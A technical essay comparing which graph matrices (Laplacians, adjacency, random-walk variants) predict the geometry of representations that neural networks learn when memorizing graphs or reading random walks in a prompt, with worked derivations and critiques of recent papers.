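With a one-sided window, the co-occurrence table describes a directed graph and is generally not symmetric, so its singular vectors matter, as they did for P. The table for right-hand contexts is the transpose of the table for left-hand contexts, because j is to the right of i whenever i is to the left of j. Transposing a matrix keeps its singular values and swaps its left and right singular vectors. Apart from word2vec's adjustment to the noise frequencies, the word vectors from a left-hand window should therefore resemble the context vectors from a right-hand window. The 0.03 gap between the two windows on SimLex-999 for subtitles suggests that the word and context vectors of a single factorization hold somewhat different information about the same words.

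## Which eigenvectors survive training in models that memorize a graph

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on pairs of neighbouring nodes from a fixed graph, the only data a random walk provides with a context window of one step. The model learns to predict the second node in each pair from the first. No example contains information about nodes more than one step apart.

A model can memorize a graph's edges in two ways. In what Noroozizadeh and colleagues call associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, roughly orthogonal to all the others, and a weight matrix between the input and output vectors stores the edges. This weight matrix is a rotated copy of the adjacency matrix A. In geometric memory, a form of implicit factorization, the node vectors themselves encode the graph, and their inner products determine the predictions. A spectral theory can predict the arrangement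 of the node vectors only in geometric memory.

### Learning a graph from its edges

The large graphs in these experiments are path-stars, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root node, and some have about 50,000 nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention, on these graphs. Their four small graphs are a path-star with four paths, a 4×4 grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. For these, they used a one-layer Transformer with 32 dimensions, a small Mamba model, and a linear network with one trainable matrix between its input and output vectors, usually with 512 dimensions. The models had tied weights by default.

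Models trained only on edges learned vectors that also reflect the graph's wider structure. In the large path-stars, the vector for the last node of a path was closer to the vector for the first node of that path than to those for the first nodes of other paths, although the first and last nodes never appeared together in training. On the small ring, the similarity between two nodes' vectors fell gradually as the distance between the nodes along the ring increased.

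This structure helps with a task that requires several steps at once. Given the last node of a path, the model must name the first node after the root. Models trained on the edges, and on this task for 75% of the paths, reached up to 100% accuracy on the remaining paths. A Transformer with its node vectors frozen at random values still failed at path-finding after 50,000 passes through the data.

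It is less clear why the geometry forms at all. The linear network could have used a lookup matrix instead. With frozen node vectors, it memorized each small graph that way in two gradient steps, while the geometry took 100 steps or more to appear. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also estimate that, for rings and path-stars, a lookup needs at most about twice as much storage as a geometry, so compactness gives the geometry little advantage. They do not explain why the geometry forms anyway, and turn to a model without a middle matrix, where they can study which eigenvectors the geometry uses.

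### The tied two-layer model

The simplest model represents each node with one vector, used as both input and output. These vectors are the rows of a matrix V with 100 columns. V has more columns than the graph has nodes, so the model has enough dimensions to keep every eigenvector. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it with softmax cross-entropy for 2,000 steps, continuing well after it had memorized the edges.

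Let Q be the matrix of the model's predicted probabilities, which come from applying softmax to each row of VVᵀ. Each training step changes V by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − Q) + (D⁻¹A − Q)ᵀ

and η is the learning rate. Row i of D⁻¹A contains the correct proportions for node i's neighbours, and row i of Q contains the model's predictions. Where the model's prediction is too low, the entry of D⁻¹A − Q is positive, and the step moves the two nodes' vectors towards each other. The transpose appears because every vector is an input in some examples and an output in others.

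Suppose that the vectors start out long and random. Each has a much larger inner product with itself than with any other, so softmax assigns nearly all the probability to the node itself and Q is close to the identity matrix. Then

C ≈ D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − 2I = −(L_rw + L_rwᵀ)

This matrix is the random-walk Laplacian plus its transpose, with the sign reversed. Its eigenvalues are just below zero for smooth patterns and strongly negative for rough ones.

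On the 15-node ring, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. C's initial eigenvalue is −0.17 for the pair that completes one cycle around the ring, −0.66 for the pair that completes two, and −3.96 for the roughest pair. Each training step multiplies an eigenvector's share of V by 1 plus η times the corresponding eigenvalue. If C stayed constant, 100 steps with η = 0.01 would leave 84% of the one-cycle pair's initial share, 51% of the two-cycle pair's and 2% of the roughest pair's.

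But C changes during training. As the rough modes fade, the vectors of nearby nodes become more alike, and the model assigns less probability to the input node itself. This raises the eigenvalues of C. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the eigenvalues of the smoothest modes reach zero first, so those modes stop shrinking while the others keep fading. Training ends when V contains only modes that C maps to zero. C itself can't become zero, because the model would have to assign zero probability to each input node, which softmax doesn't allow.

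This account depends on the vectors' starting length. With 100 dimensions and entries of standard deviation 1, a vector's squared length is about 100, so Q is almost exactly the identity. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the default for the small models, the squared length is about 0.04 and Q is nearly uniform. The smooth modes of the ring then have positive eigenvalues. Training still favours them, but because they grow from the beginning, not because they decay more slowly under a negative Laplacian.

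### Observed steps and an exact case

Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove the formula for ΔV, but several later steps rely on observation. They assume that VVᵀ and Q + Qᵀ have approximately the same eigenvectors throughout training, which they saw in their runs but have not proved. There is no general reason to expect this, since softmax acts on individual entries. Their bounds on the eigenvalues assume that Q is nearly symmetric, that all vectors have the same length and that degrees are roughly equal. They also point out that an eigenvalue that starts closer to zero might rise more slowly, so it need not reach zero first. They leave open what solution the model reaches and how fast.

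For a ring, we can work out exactly where training ends. If VVᵀ starts as a multiple of the identity, symmetry keeps every matrix in the calculation circulant, so they all have the same sines and cosines as eigenvectors. The loss is convex in the inner products, so with at least as many dimensions as nodes, any V is a global minimum if CV = 0 and C has no positive eigenvalues.

On the 15-node ring, a circle with a squared radius of about 6.1 meets both conditions. At this radius, the model assigns 40% probability to the input node, 24% to each neighbour and 5% to each node two steps away. C has an eigenvalue of 0 for the one-cycle pair and −0.06 for the two-cycle pair. The circle is therefore the best solution for a tied model, apart from a flat component that does not affect the softmax. This agrees with the two-dimensional embedding that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found for their ring.

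They emphasize that the low-dimensional result appears without a dimension limit, a penalty on the weights or data about longer walks. Tying still constrains the model, however. The circle has a loss of 1.43 per prediction, while a model with unconstrained inner products could get arbitrarily close to 0.69, the loss from giving each neighbour a probability of one half. To approach that loss, the unconstrained model would have to push the logits of all non-neighbours towards −∞. This could explain why Zhao and Thrampoulidis found weights that grow without limit in untied models, while the tied model appears to settle.

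Results on a small ring may also overstate how quickly training removes the other modes. On a ring of 60 nodes, the best tied solution is again a circle, but the eigenvalue of the two-cycle pair is only −0.00024. Near the end of training, at the same learning rate, that pair would fade about 250 times more slowly than on the 15-node ring. Even a long run could therefore end before several smooth modes have faded.

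### Early stopping and long training

Under squared error, training time has the opposite effect because the model learns stronger modes first, as in the simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already derived this order for linear networks with a hidden layer, where the time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength.

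A wide tied model that fits A on the 15-node ring with squared error, starting from very small vectors, eventually learns all seven positive modes of A. These are the flat mode, with eigenvalue 2, and three pairs with eigenvalues 1.83, 1.34 and 0.62. The last pair takes about three times as long to appear as the first, apart from a logarithmic factor, so stopping early leaves a circle, while full training adds the other two pairs. With cross-entropy and long starting vectors, all modes are present at the beginning, and only the circle remains after long training.

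Under squared error, the order in which a network learns modes depends on its architecture and the weights in the loss, as well as on the matrix. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds that all modes develop at essentially the same time in a network without a hidden layer. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a two-layer model also learns all modes simultaneously under a particular weighted squared error. In both cases, stopping training early doesn't favour the strongest modes.

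Long training with cross-entropy may let one mode dominate. When degrees are unequal, the leading eigenvalue of D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − 2I is usually positive, so its mode grows while the others shrink. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this eigenvalue to be slightly positive in their graphs and suggest stopping before its mode dominates. For a star with 17 outer nodes, the eigenvalue would be 2.37.

They contrast this with the symmetric normalized Laplacian and describe its trivial eigenvector as constant. That is wrong unless all degrees are equal, because the eigenvector is D^(1/2)·1, with entries √d_i. The leading eigenvector of the matrix that Yang and colleagues use for graphs in a prompt also has entries √d_i.

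### Which matrix the derivation selects

Noroozizadeh and colleagues name both a negative Laplacian, "roughly given by" A − D, and the adjacency matrix A as the source of the eigenvectors. Their derivation uses a third matrix, D⁻¹A plus its transpose.

These descriptions give the same eigenvectors on a regular graph. They can't all do so on a connected graph with unequal degrees, because A and A − D have different eigenvectors there. In the earlier example of a common and a rare word, the second eigenvector is (0.29, −0.96) for A, (0.71, −0.71) for A − D and (0.55, −0.83) for D⁻¹A plus its transpose. Of the four small graphs, only the ring is regular, so the difference affects most of the experiments.

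Part of the ambiguity comes from how training samples the edges. The derivation assumes that examples start from every node equally often, but the paper's general description of the data has edges sampled uniformly, so a node with twice the degree starts twice as many examples. Row i of D⁻¹A − Q then gets the weight d_i, and C becomes 2A − DQ − QᵀD. If Q is close to the identity, C is approximately 2(A − D) = −2L.

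The table gives C at the start of training for both kinds of sampling. J is the matrix of ones, and d is the list of degrees.

| Sampling | Long starting vectors | Short starting vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every node equally often | D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − 2I | D⁻¹A + (D⁻¹A)ᵀ − (2/n)J |
| Every edge equally often | 2(A − D) | 2A − (d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ)/n |

With uniform sampling over edges, long vectors initially follow L, while short ones initially follow A with a correction for degree. In a wide tied model, the initial vector length affects the course of training more than its result. The convex loss has at most one minimum, apart from a shift that leaves the loss unchanged, so training from either start should approach the same inner products if it runs long enough. The sampling scheme, however, changes the loss and therefore its minimum.

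On an irregular graph, the final vectors may not be exact eigenvectors of any of these matrices, because they must lie in the null space of the final C, which depends on Q as well as on the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare the trained vectors with Laplacian eigenvectors in plots and by projection, and the smooth eigenvectors clearly dominate. They don't compare the candidate matrices with one another, so their experiments don't show which Laplacian's eigenvectors fit best.

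### Zigzag modes in untied and deeper models

A tied two-layer model can't represent modes with negative eigenvalues. On the 15-node ring, this excludes some of the strongest modes of A. After the flat mode, the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are −1.96, for a pair of zigzag modes, and 1.83, for the pair that forms the circle. An untied model fit with squared error would therefore represent the zigzag pair before the circle.

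Zigzag modes also help reduce the softmax loss. Positive modes alone give every node a large inner product with itself, which is why the tied model on the ring wastes 40% of its probability on the input node. Negative modes reduce these inner products. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a Transformer with untied weights, neighbours had low or negative similarity, while nodes two steps apart were close together. Tied models with a middle layer can do the same, because that layer can make a mode's contribution negative. The zigzags were most noticeable without weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights at each training step.

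Adding an edge from each node to itself removes much of the incentive to learn zigzags, since the input node becomes a correct answer. It also adds 1 to every eigenvalue of A on an unweighted graph. On the 15-node ring, the zigzag pair goes from −1.96 to −0.96 and the circle pair from 1.83 to 2.83. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that self-edges usually made the zigzags disappear, and the linear network's vectors on the ring became much smoother. They still consider zigzags a form of geometric memory, because these modes approximately divide the graph into two groups with most edges running between them.

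Deeper models don't always form a geometry. The linear network with 512 dimensions could store the ring's edges with or without one, depending on the training settings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for a geometry by removing the connections between different directions from the middle matrix and checking whether every neighbour still scored above every non-neighbour. They call the smallest gap between the two scores the geometric margin. It was 7.87 with short starting vectors and a learning rate of 0.01. With starting entries of standard deviation 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, it was −0.75, and the vectors were nearly orthogonal. A higher learning rate, strong weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the second setup more geometric.

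Besides changing signs, the middle layers can select among a subject's attributes. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the data are facts with several kinds of relation, and a subject's vector is a sum of its attributes' vectors. A later layer picks out the attribute that matches the relation in the question. Because the output also depends on the relation, the graph of all facts is not enough to describe the model.

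### Memorized rings without distances

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, reach a less favourable conclusion about geometry. They trained eight-layer Transformers with 128 dimensions on graphs of 60 nodes until at least 99.9% of the top predictions were correct neighbours. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the nodes' vectors. The correlation is 1 if both distances rank all pairs of nodes in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.

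Reddy and colleagues built their small-world graphs by connecting each node in a ring to its four nearest nodes, then randomly rewiring about 20% of the edges. These graphs had edges in both directions, while the chain, ring and 3-regular graphs had edges in only one. In a separate experiment, they trained on both directions for every graph.

| Graph | Final layer | Input vectors | Final layer, all edges in both directions |
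| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The near-zero correlations for one-way chains and rings are consistent with a factorization theory. In a one-way ring, each node has exactly one successor, so A is a permutation matrix and all its singular values are 1. A balanced untied fit therefore makes all the node vectors orthogonal and equally long. Every pair is then equally far apart, so the vectors' distances can't reveal distances in the graph. A bottleneck wouldn't help, because no mode is stronger than the others. The results for different embedding sizes match this explanation. For 3-regular graphs, the correlation was 0.28 with 256 dimensions and 0.62 with 32, but for the one-way ring it was still 0.05 with 32.

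Edge direction matters less in a tied two-layer model, because C includes the transpose and so treats a one-way ring like a two-way one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also found a geometry in a tied one-layer Transformer trained on only one direction of each edge. Reddy and colleagues don't mention tying in their description of the Transformer. Their distance measure also counts steps only in the direction of the edges, so a node is 59 steps from its predecessor on the ring, even if the two vectors are next to each other on a circle.

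Training on both directions removes these problems. A perfect circle would then have a correlation of 1, but the ring reached only 0.15. Noroozizadeh and colleagues mainly examined token embeddings, while the main results of Reddy and colleagues come from the final layer. This difference doesn't explain the gap between the two papers, because the ring's correlation in the one-way experiment was also near zero at the input. Attention is not the cause either, since a model with only an embedding and a linear output layer had a correlation of 0.55 on small-world graphs and −0.01 on the chain.

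The choice of probe may explain more. A balanced, untied squared-error fit that keeps every mode of the two-way 60-node ring gives a rank correlation of only about 0.05, even though its vectors reproduce A exactly. Each smooth mode has an equally strong zigzag partner, and together they hide most of the distances. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a full factorization can look purely local in a table of similarities. They also warn about the opposite error in their own three-dimensional plots of the deeper models, which use UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data that can make local structure look global.

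Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation: nodes in a ring are interchangeable, so the task doesn't determine where each should go. Their rewiring experiment makes this hard to accept as the main cause. Before rewiring, the ring with four neighbours per node has 120 symmetries, as many as an ordinary two-way ring, yet its correlation was 0.56. Rewiring 10% of the edges removed all the symmetries but raised the correlation only to 0.64.

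The spectra of these two rings differ much more than their symmetries do. In the ordinary ring, eigenvalues run from −2 to 2, and the negative eigenvalues mirror the positive. In the ring with four neighbours per node, the strongest smooth pair has an eigenvalue of 3.9, while the most negative eigenvalue is about −2.2. Smooth modes therefore stand out more, which would make distances easier to recover. Neither paper tests this explanation, and it doesn't account for softmax or depth.

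The papers agree that memorizing a graph doesn't guarantee a geometry, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues themselves produced an associative ring by changing the starting vectors and learning rate. They disagree more about how often a geometry forms when a model memorizes a ring under ordinary training, and their setups differ in graph size, depth, weight decay and learning rate. One could test whether the two-way ring with a correlation of 0.15 has a circle by projecting its vectors onto the smooth and zigzag modes separately. A strong one-cycle pair would show that the model learned the circle and the distance probe missed it.

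## Which graph a language model represents when the graph is in its prompt

A language model can also learn a graph from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4×4 grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words visited by a random walk on the grid, without mentioning the grid in the prompt. At each step, the model has to predict a word next to the current one on the grid, and its score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours.

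The contexts ran to about 1,400 tokens, with one token per word. For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over the last 50 tokens, usually at layer 26 of 32, and applied PCA to the averages. With a long enough context, the averages formed a recognisable grid in the first two components. They found similar structure for a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal lattice of 30, and in smaller Llama and Gemma models. The ring prompts listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

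### Energy and the choice of L

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations match the graph using the Dirichlet energy, which is low when words adjacent in the graph have similar vectors. The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They hypothesize that the model implicitly minimizes this energy.

The energy is zero if all words have the same vector. The theorem excludes that solution by requiring several singular values of the activation matrix to stay above fixed, distinct minimums. In the lowest-energy matrix that meets this condition, the largest singular value corresponds to the constant pattern, the second to the Fiedler vector of L, and the third to L's third eigenvector. Centring removes the constant pattern, so the first two principal components are L's second and third eigenvectors, a pair known as the spectral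 embedding. The measured cosine similarities between the components and these eigenvectors were 0.950 and 0.954 for the grid, 0.942 and 0.930 for the ring, and 0.745 and 0.755 for the hexagonal lattice.

L appears in this theorem because the singular values are computed with all words weighted equally. Weighting words by degree would give L_rw instead. Falling energy is compatible with both Laplacians, so it doesn't show which one the activations follow. Yang and colleagues also doubt that minimizing energy is the cause, since the energy levels off well above zero even though zero-energy solutions are easy to find.

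### Attention as an average over neighbours

Yang and colleagues start from attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier positions. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. Suppose the current word is x and a head spreads its weight evenly over all earlier occurrences of x's graph neighbours. Let π_y be the share of the walk spent at word y, and suppose that y's vector has settled to z_y. Word y then appears in the average in proportion to π_y, so the head's output for x is

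z′_x = Σ_y A_xy π_y z_y / Σ_y A_xy π_y

Multiplying the top and bottom by π_x turns the weight on y into an entry of a transition matrix:

P_π = D_π⁻¹ A_π, where (A_π)_xy = π_x A_xy π_y

Here D_π contains the row sums of A_π. The head therefore averages over a reweighted graph, in which an edge is heavier if the walk often visits both its ends. Yang and colleagues prove that if the input vectors to such a head converge as the context grows, its output vectors also converge, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the position.

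They describe π as the leading eigenvector of A, rescaled to sum to one. For a simple random walk, π is proportional to degree, which generally differs from the leading eigenvector when degrees are unequal. On the 4×4 grid, corner words have degree 2 and the four inner words have degree 4, so the walk visits an inner word twice as often as a corner word. The leading eigenvector of A gives a ratio of 2.6 instead.

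With the correct frequencies, edge weights on the grid are proportional to d_x d_y, which gives 6 between a corner and a side word, 9 between two side words, 12 between a side word and an inner word, and 16 between two inner words. For a side word, P_π puts 22% of the weight on the corner, 33% on the neighboring side word and 44% on the inner word, while the ordinary P puts a third on each. On a ring, all words have the same degree, so P_π and P are identical.

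### How repeated layers favour slow modes

A full layer in this theory mixes four kinds of attention. A share ρ_self goes to earlier occurrences of the same word and a share ρ_nbr to its neighbours. The rest goes to all words in proportion to their frequency, or to the first token in the prompt, where attention heads often put weight they have no other use for. These last two kinds add the same vector to every word, so they affect only the constant pattern. Any other pattern across words that is an eigenvector of P_π with eigenvalue λ gets multiplied by

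ρ_self + ρ_nbr λ

at each layer. The slow modes, which change little between neighbours, have the largest λ and so gain on the others with depth.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The factor becomes 1 + ρ_self + ρ_nbr λ, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this slows convergence. On the 4×4 grid, the two modes that form the grid picture have λ = 0.72, and the next mode has λ = 0.41. If ρ_self and ρ_nbr were both 0.2 at every layer, the ratio of the pair's size to the next mode's would increase about 660-fold over 32 layers without residual connections, but only 4.7-fold with them.

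Residual connections help to suppress zigzag modes. A grid is bipartite, so P_π has an eigenvalue of −1 for the pattern that alternates between neighbours. With neighbour attention alone, this pattern would flip sign at every layer without fading, while the grid modes shrank. Self-attention and residual connections prevent this by adding a positive number to the factor by which each layer multiplies each mode. The theory also requires the average over neighbours to be added with a positive sign. A head can transform this average before adding it to the residual stream, and if it reversed the sign, zigzag modes would grow relative to the grid modes.

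The main theorem shows that the fast modes vanish relative to the slow ones when the context length goes to infinity first and then the number of layers does. Between attention layers, the model applies other operations, such as feedforward networks, to each token's vector separately. The theorem assumes that these operations stretch the slow and fast parts by bounded factors that don't reverse the effect of attention. Yang and colleagues show that invertible linear maps have such bounds. For nonlinear operations, which can mix the modes, the bounds remain an assumption.

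The theorem applies to the word vectors after multiplication by D_π^(1/2). In that form, they follow the leading eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix

S_π = D_π^(−1/2) A_π D_π^(−1/2)

Undoing the multiplication gives the eigenvectors of P_π, so the word vectors themselves should follow the random-walk Laplacian of the reweighted graph. Yang and colleagues also give the trivial eigenvector of S_π as D_π^(−1/2)·1, but it is actually D_π^(1/2)·1. They are still right to start from the second eigenvector, because the trivial mode is constant in the word vectors and centring removes it.

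### Where attention goes

Yang and colleagues assume the attention pattern rather than deriving it. They report that over 72% of the attention weight in real models fits the pattern, falling on the same word, its neighbours or the first token. They left out attention to all words because that category would cover every position by definition.

This check supports neighbour averaging only loosely. Attention to the first token is unrelated to the graph, and on the 4×4 grid, attention spread evenly over a long context would put 28% on the same word and its neighbours. The check also doesn't measure how attention divides among the neighbours, which is the only way P_π and P differ.

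An induction head, the best-known kind of head for this task, would give P. It finds earlier occurrences of the current word x and attends to the words that followed them. In a random walk, each neighbour of x follows x equally often, so averaging over these successors gives the ordinary transition probabilities. To get P_π, a head must also attend to neighbours of x where the walk reached them from other words. Yang and colleagues call their pattern a generalization of induction heads, but it gives a different matrix.

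Arditi argues for a simpler mechanism in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token into the position after it. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so this copying mixes each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors. When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest previous-token heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the grid fell from about 90% to 30% and the grid disappeared from the PCA plot. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy to about 40%, but the grid was still visible in the plot.

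Arditi also gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once, which was enough to produce a clear grid. This step multiplies the vectors by I + P. Because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, the principal components approximately follow the left singular vectors of I + P. On an irregular graph, these differ from the eigenvectors of P. One mixing step doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a long context, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Arditi suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues may give a fuller account.

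### The compressed edges of the grid

Yang and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B using activations from positions 2,360 to 2,560. They plotted the first two principal components next to the predicted eigenvectors and judged the match close, but gave no numerical score. According to the caption, the predicted eigenvectors are those of S_π, although their theorem implies those of P_π.

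The distinction matters for explaining why the grid in the activations is wide in the middle and narrow near its border. Park and colleagues attribute this to the border words being visited less often, while Yang and colleagues attribute it more specifically to the edge weights in A_π.

The table gives the predictions for a 4×4 grid, calculated from the second and third eigenvectors of each matrix, or from singular vectors for I + P. Lengths are relative to an edge between two inner words. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each matrix's eigenvectors and the matching eigenvectors of L.

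| Matrix | Corner–side edge | Side–side edge | Side–inner edge | Similarity to L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1 |
| P | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| P_π | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| I + P (one mixing step) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.991 |
| S_π | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.966 |
| A | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.961 |

L already has a narrow border, even though it involves no visit frequencies. Going from P to P_π makes the border edges longer relative to the central ones, because the heavier central edges pull the inner words together. This is the opposite of the effect Yang and colleagues describe. S_π compresses the border strongly, but mainly because its eigenvectors contain the factor D_π^(1/2), which moves well-connected words outwards and corners inwards. The theorem removes this factor from the word vectors.

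A second panel in the same figure also has a labelling problem. Its caption describes the plot as both an idealized grid and the second and third eigenvectors of A, but on a 4×4 grid those eigenvectors put each corner word at the same point as the inner word diagonally next to it. An idealized grid must therefore come from some other matrix.

We can't choose between the matrices using the similarities of about 0.95 that Park and colleagues measured, because every matrix in the table is closer to L than the activations are. This includes A, whose picture isn't a proper grid. The ring doesn't help either, because all the matrices have the same eigenvectors there. Measured lengths of the different kinds of edge would be more informative, but neither paper reports them.

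Yang and colleagues ran two further tests that concern slow modes in general. In the first, they rescaled the activations to the same overall size at each layer. Total energy fell across layers while the energy in the first two modes rose, as the theory predicts. In the second, they made the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time. With enough context, the model stopped predicting invalid steps, which they take as evidence that it suppresses fast modes. But a model that only copied each word's most common successors would also ignore rare jumps.

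### Competing graphs

A prompt can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, with no consecutive days next to each other. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. At layer 21, however, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The ordinary week is a rough pattern on the new ring, so it should fade in the limit that Yang and colleagues study, but it can remain the strongest pattern in a real model of finite depth.

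In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that mixed segments from two walks, one on a 16-word grid and one on a 16-word ring. In one version, both graphs used the same words. When half the text came from each walk, the activations represented both graphs, in orthogonal directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local transitions would produce a single blended graph. But a blended graph could look similar. If the two graphs arrange the words in unrelated ways, the smooth patterns of one are nearly uncorrelated with those of the other, and an average of the two transition matrices can contain both sets of patterns.

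Their energy measure gives weaker support than their plots. They divide the energy by the degree-weighted variation, which makes L_rw the relevant Laplacian. A better match to the graph should lower this measure, but for the ring it went from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. A perfect circle of 16 words would score 0.08, and unrelated vectors would score about 1.07. Most of the variation between the words' activations therefore doesn't follow the circle, even when the first two components show one.

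### Whether the model uses the graph

The first two components do affect predictions. When Park and colleagues moved a grid word along them to another word's position, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the second word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the grid. The probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89% to 70%, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. The geometry therefore contributes to the task, although the model can do much of it by other means.

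Predicting the next step of a walk is an easy test, because the model has usually seen the answer already. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on a harder task, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two steps down", expressed only as pairs of words, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word.

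On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. For the one-step version of the rule, guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The activations matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, meaning the model encodes the graph but can't readily use it for a new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models from 2025, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

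The models struggled even with ordinary next-word prediction when the walk was in the user's message and the answer had to come in a separate reply. They did well when the walk was part of the reply and they only had to continue it. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both cases, so low energy doesn't guarantee that a model can use the graph.

Examples from other graphs can make the representation more useful. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk and placement of words, before the question. Accuracy on the two-step task improved in all nine models they tested, which came from seven model families. In the three Qwen3 models they analysed in detail, the energy and the accuracy of a linear probe at recovering the graph's edges hardly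 changed.

With more demonstrations, the graph's representation in the activations moved to a subspace nearly orthogonal to the original one, and removing it damaged the predictions more. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that later layers can read the graph more easily from its new position. A spectral theory doesn't determine the orientation of the vectors, so it couldn't predict this improvement even with the right matrix.

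## What the matrices predict for the same small graphs

On the 4×4 grid, the candidate matrices gave such similar pictures that the published measurements couldn't distinguish them. For smaller graphs, a few lines of algebra give the eigenvectors exactly. On a row of four words, the candidates have different eigenvectors because the words have unequal degrees. On a ring of six equal words, they share all their eigenvectors but predict that a model would learn different ones.

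### Four words in a row

Suppose a walker moves along the path 1–2–3–4. The end words have degree 1, the inner words have degree 2, and the degrees add up to 6. Reversing the path leaves the graph unchanged, so each mode either keeps its values or flips their signs under the reversal. By symmetry, the smoothest mode that flips has the form (1, r, −r, −1), where r depends on the matrix. Here r is the position of word 2 when word 1 is at 1 and word 4 is at −1, not the co-occurrence ratio.

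For the combinatorial Laplacian L, the first two rows are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, −1, 0). Multiplying them by (1, r, −r, −1) gives

1 − r = λ and 3r − 1 = λr

Substituting the first equation into the second gives r² + 2r − 1 = 0. The positive root, r = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, gives the Fiedler vector, with λ ≈ 0.586. The negative root belongs to a rougher mode.

For M* with a window of one step, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is 3 for an end word and its neighbour, 1.5 for the two inner words and 0 for all other pairs. The corresponding entries of M* are 1, 0.4 and −2, so its first two rows are (−2, 1, −2, −2) and (1, −2, 0.4, −2). The equations become

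3r = λ and 3 − 2.4r = λr

They give r² + 0.8r − 1 = 0, so r = 0.677 and λ = 2.03.

The same method gives the other values in the table. The last column compares the gap between words 1 and 2 with the gap between words 2 and 3.

| Matrix (window of one step) | r | Outer gap / middle gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit-weighted random walk, P_π | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| L | 0.414 | 0.71 |
| P or L_rw | 0.500 | 0.50 |
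| A | 0.618 | 0.31 |
| M* | 0.677 | 0.24 |
| L_sym | 0.707 | 0.21 |
| P + Pᵀ | 0.721 | 0.19 |
| D⁻¹AD⁻¹ | 0.781 | 0.14 |
| Logarithm of 6·D⁻¹AD⁻¹, negatives set to zero | 0.832 | 0.10 |

All the matrices predict the correct word order. The visit-weighted walk, proposed for graphs in a prompt, spaces the words evenly, while the truncated logarithm puts each end word almost on top of its neighbour. But these two extreme patterns still have a cosine similarity of 0.93, so a similarity of that size between a model's activations and one matrix's eigenvector is weak evidence for that matrix over another.

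The ordering depends partly on how heavily each matrix weights the two outer edges relative to the middle one. The ratio of outer to middle edge weight is 1 in A, 1.41 in D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), 1.5 in P + Pᵀ, 2 in D⁻¹AD⁻¹ and 2.7 in the truncated logarithm. A heavier outer edge brings an end word and its neighbour closer together, so r rises in the same order.

The value for the visit-weighted walk assumes that visits are proportional to degree. If the visit frequencies were A's leading eigenvector, as Yang and colleagues describe them, r would be 0.382. Their symmetric matrix S_π gives r = 0.577. On this path, the choice between P_π and S_π affects r more than the choice between L and P.

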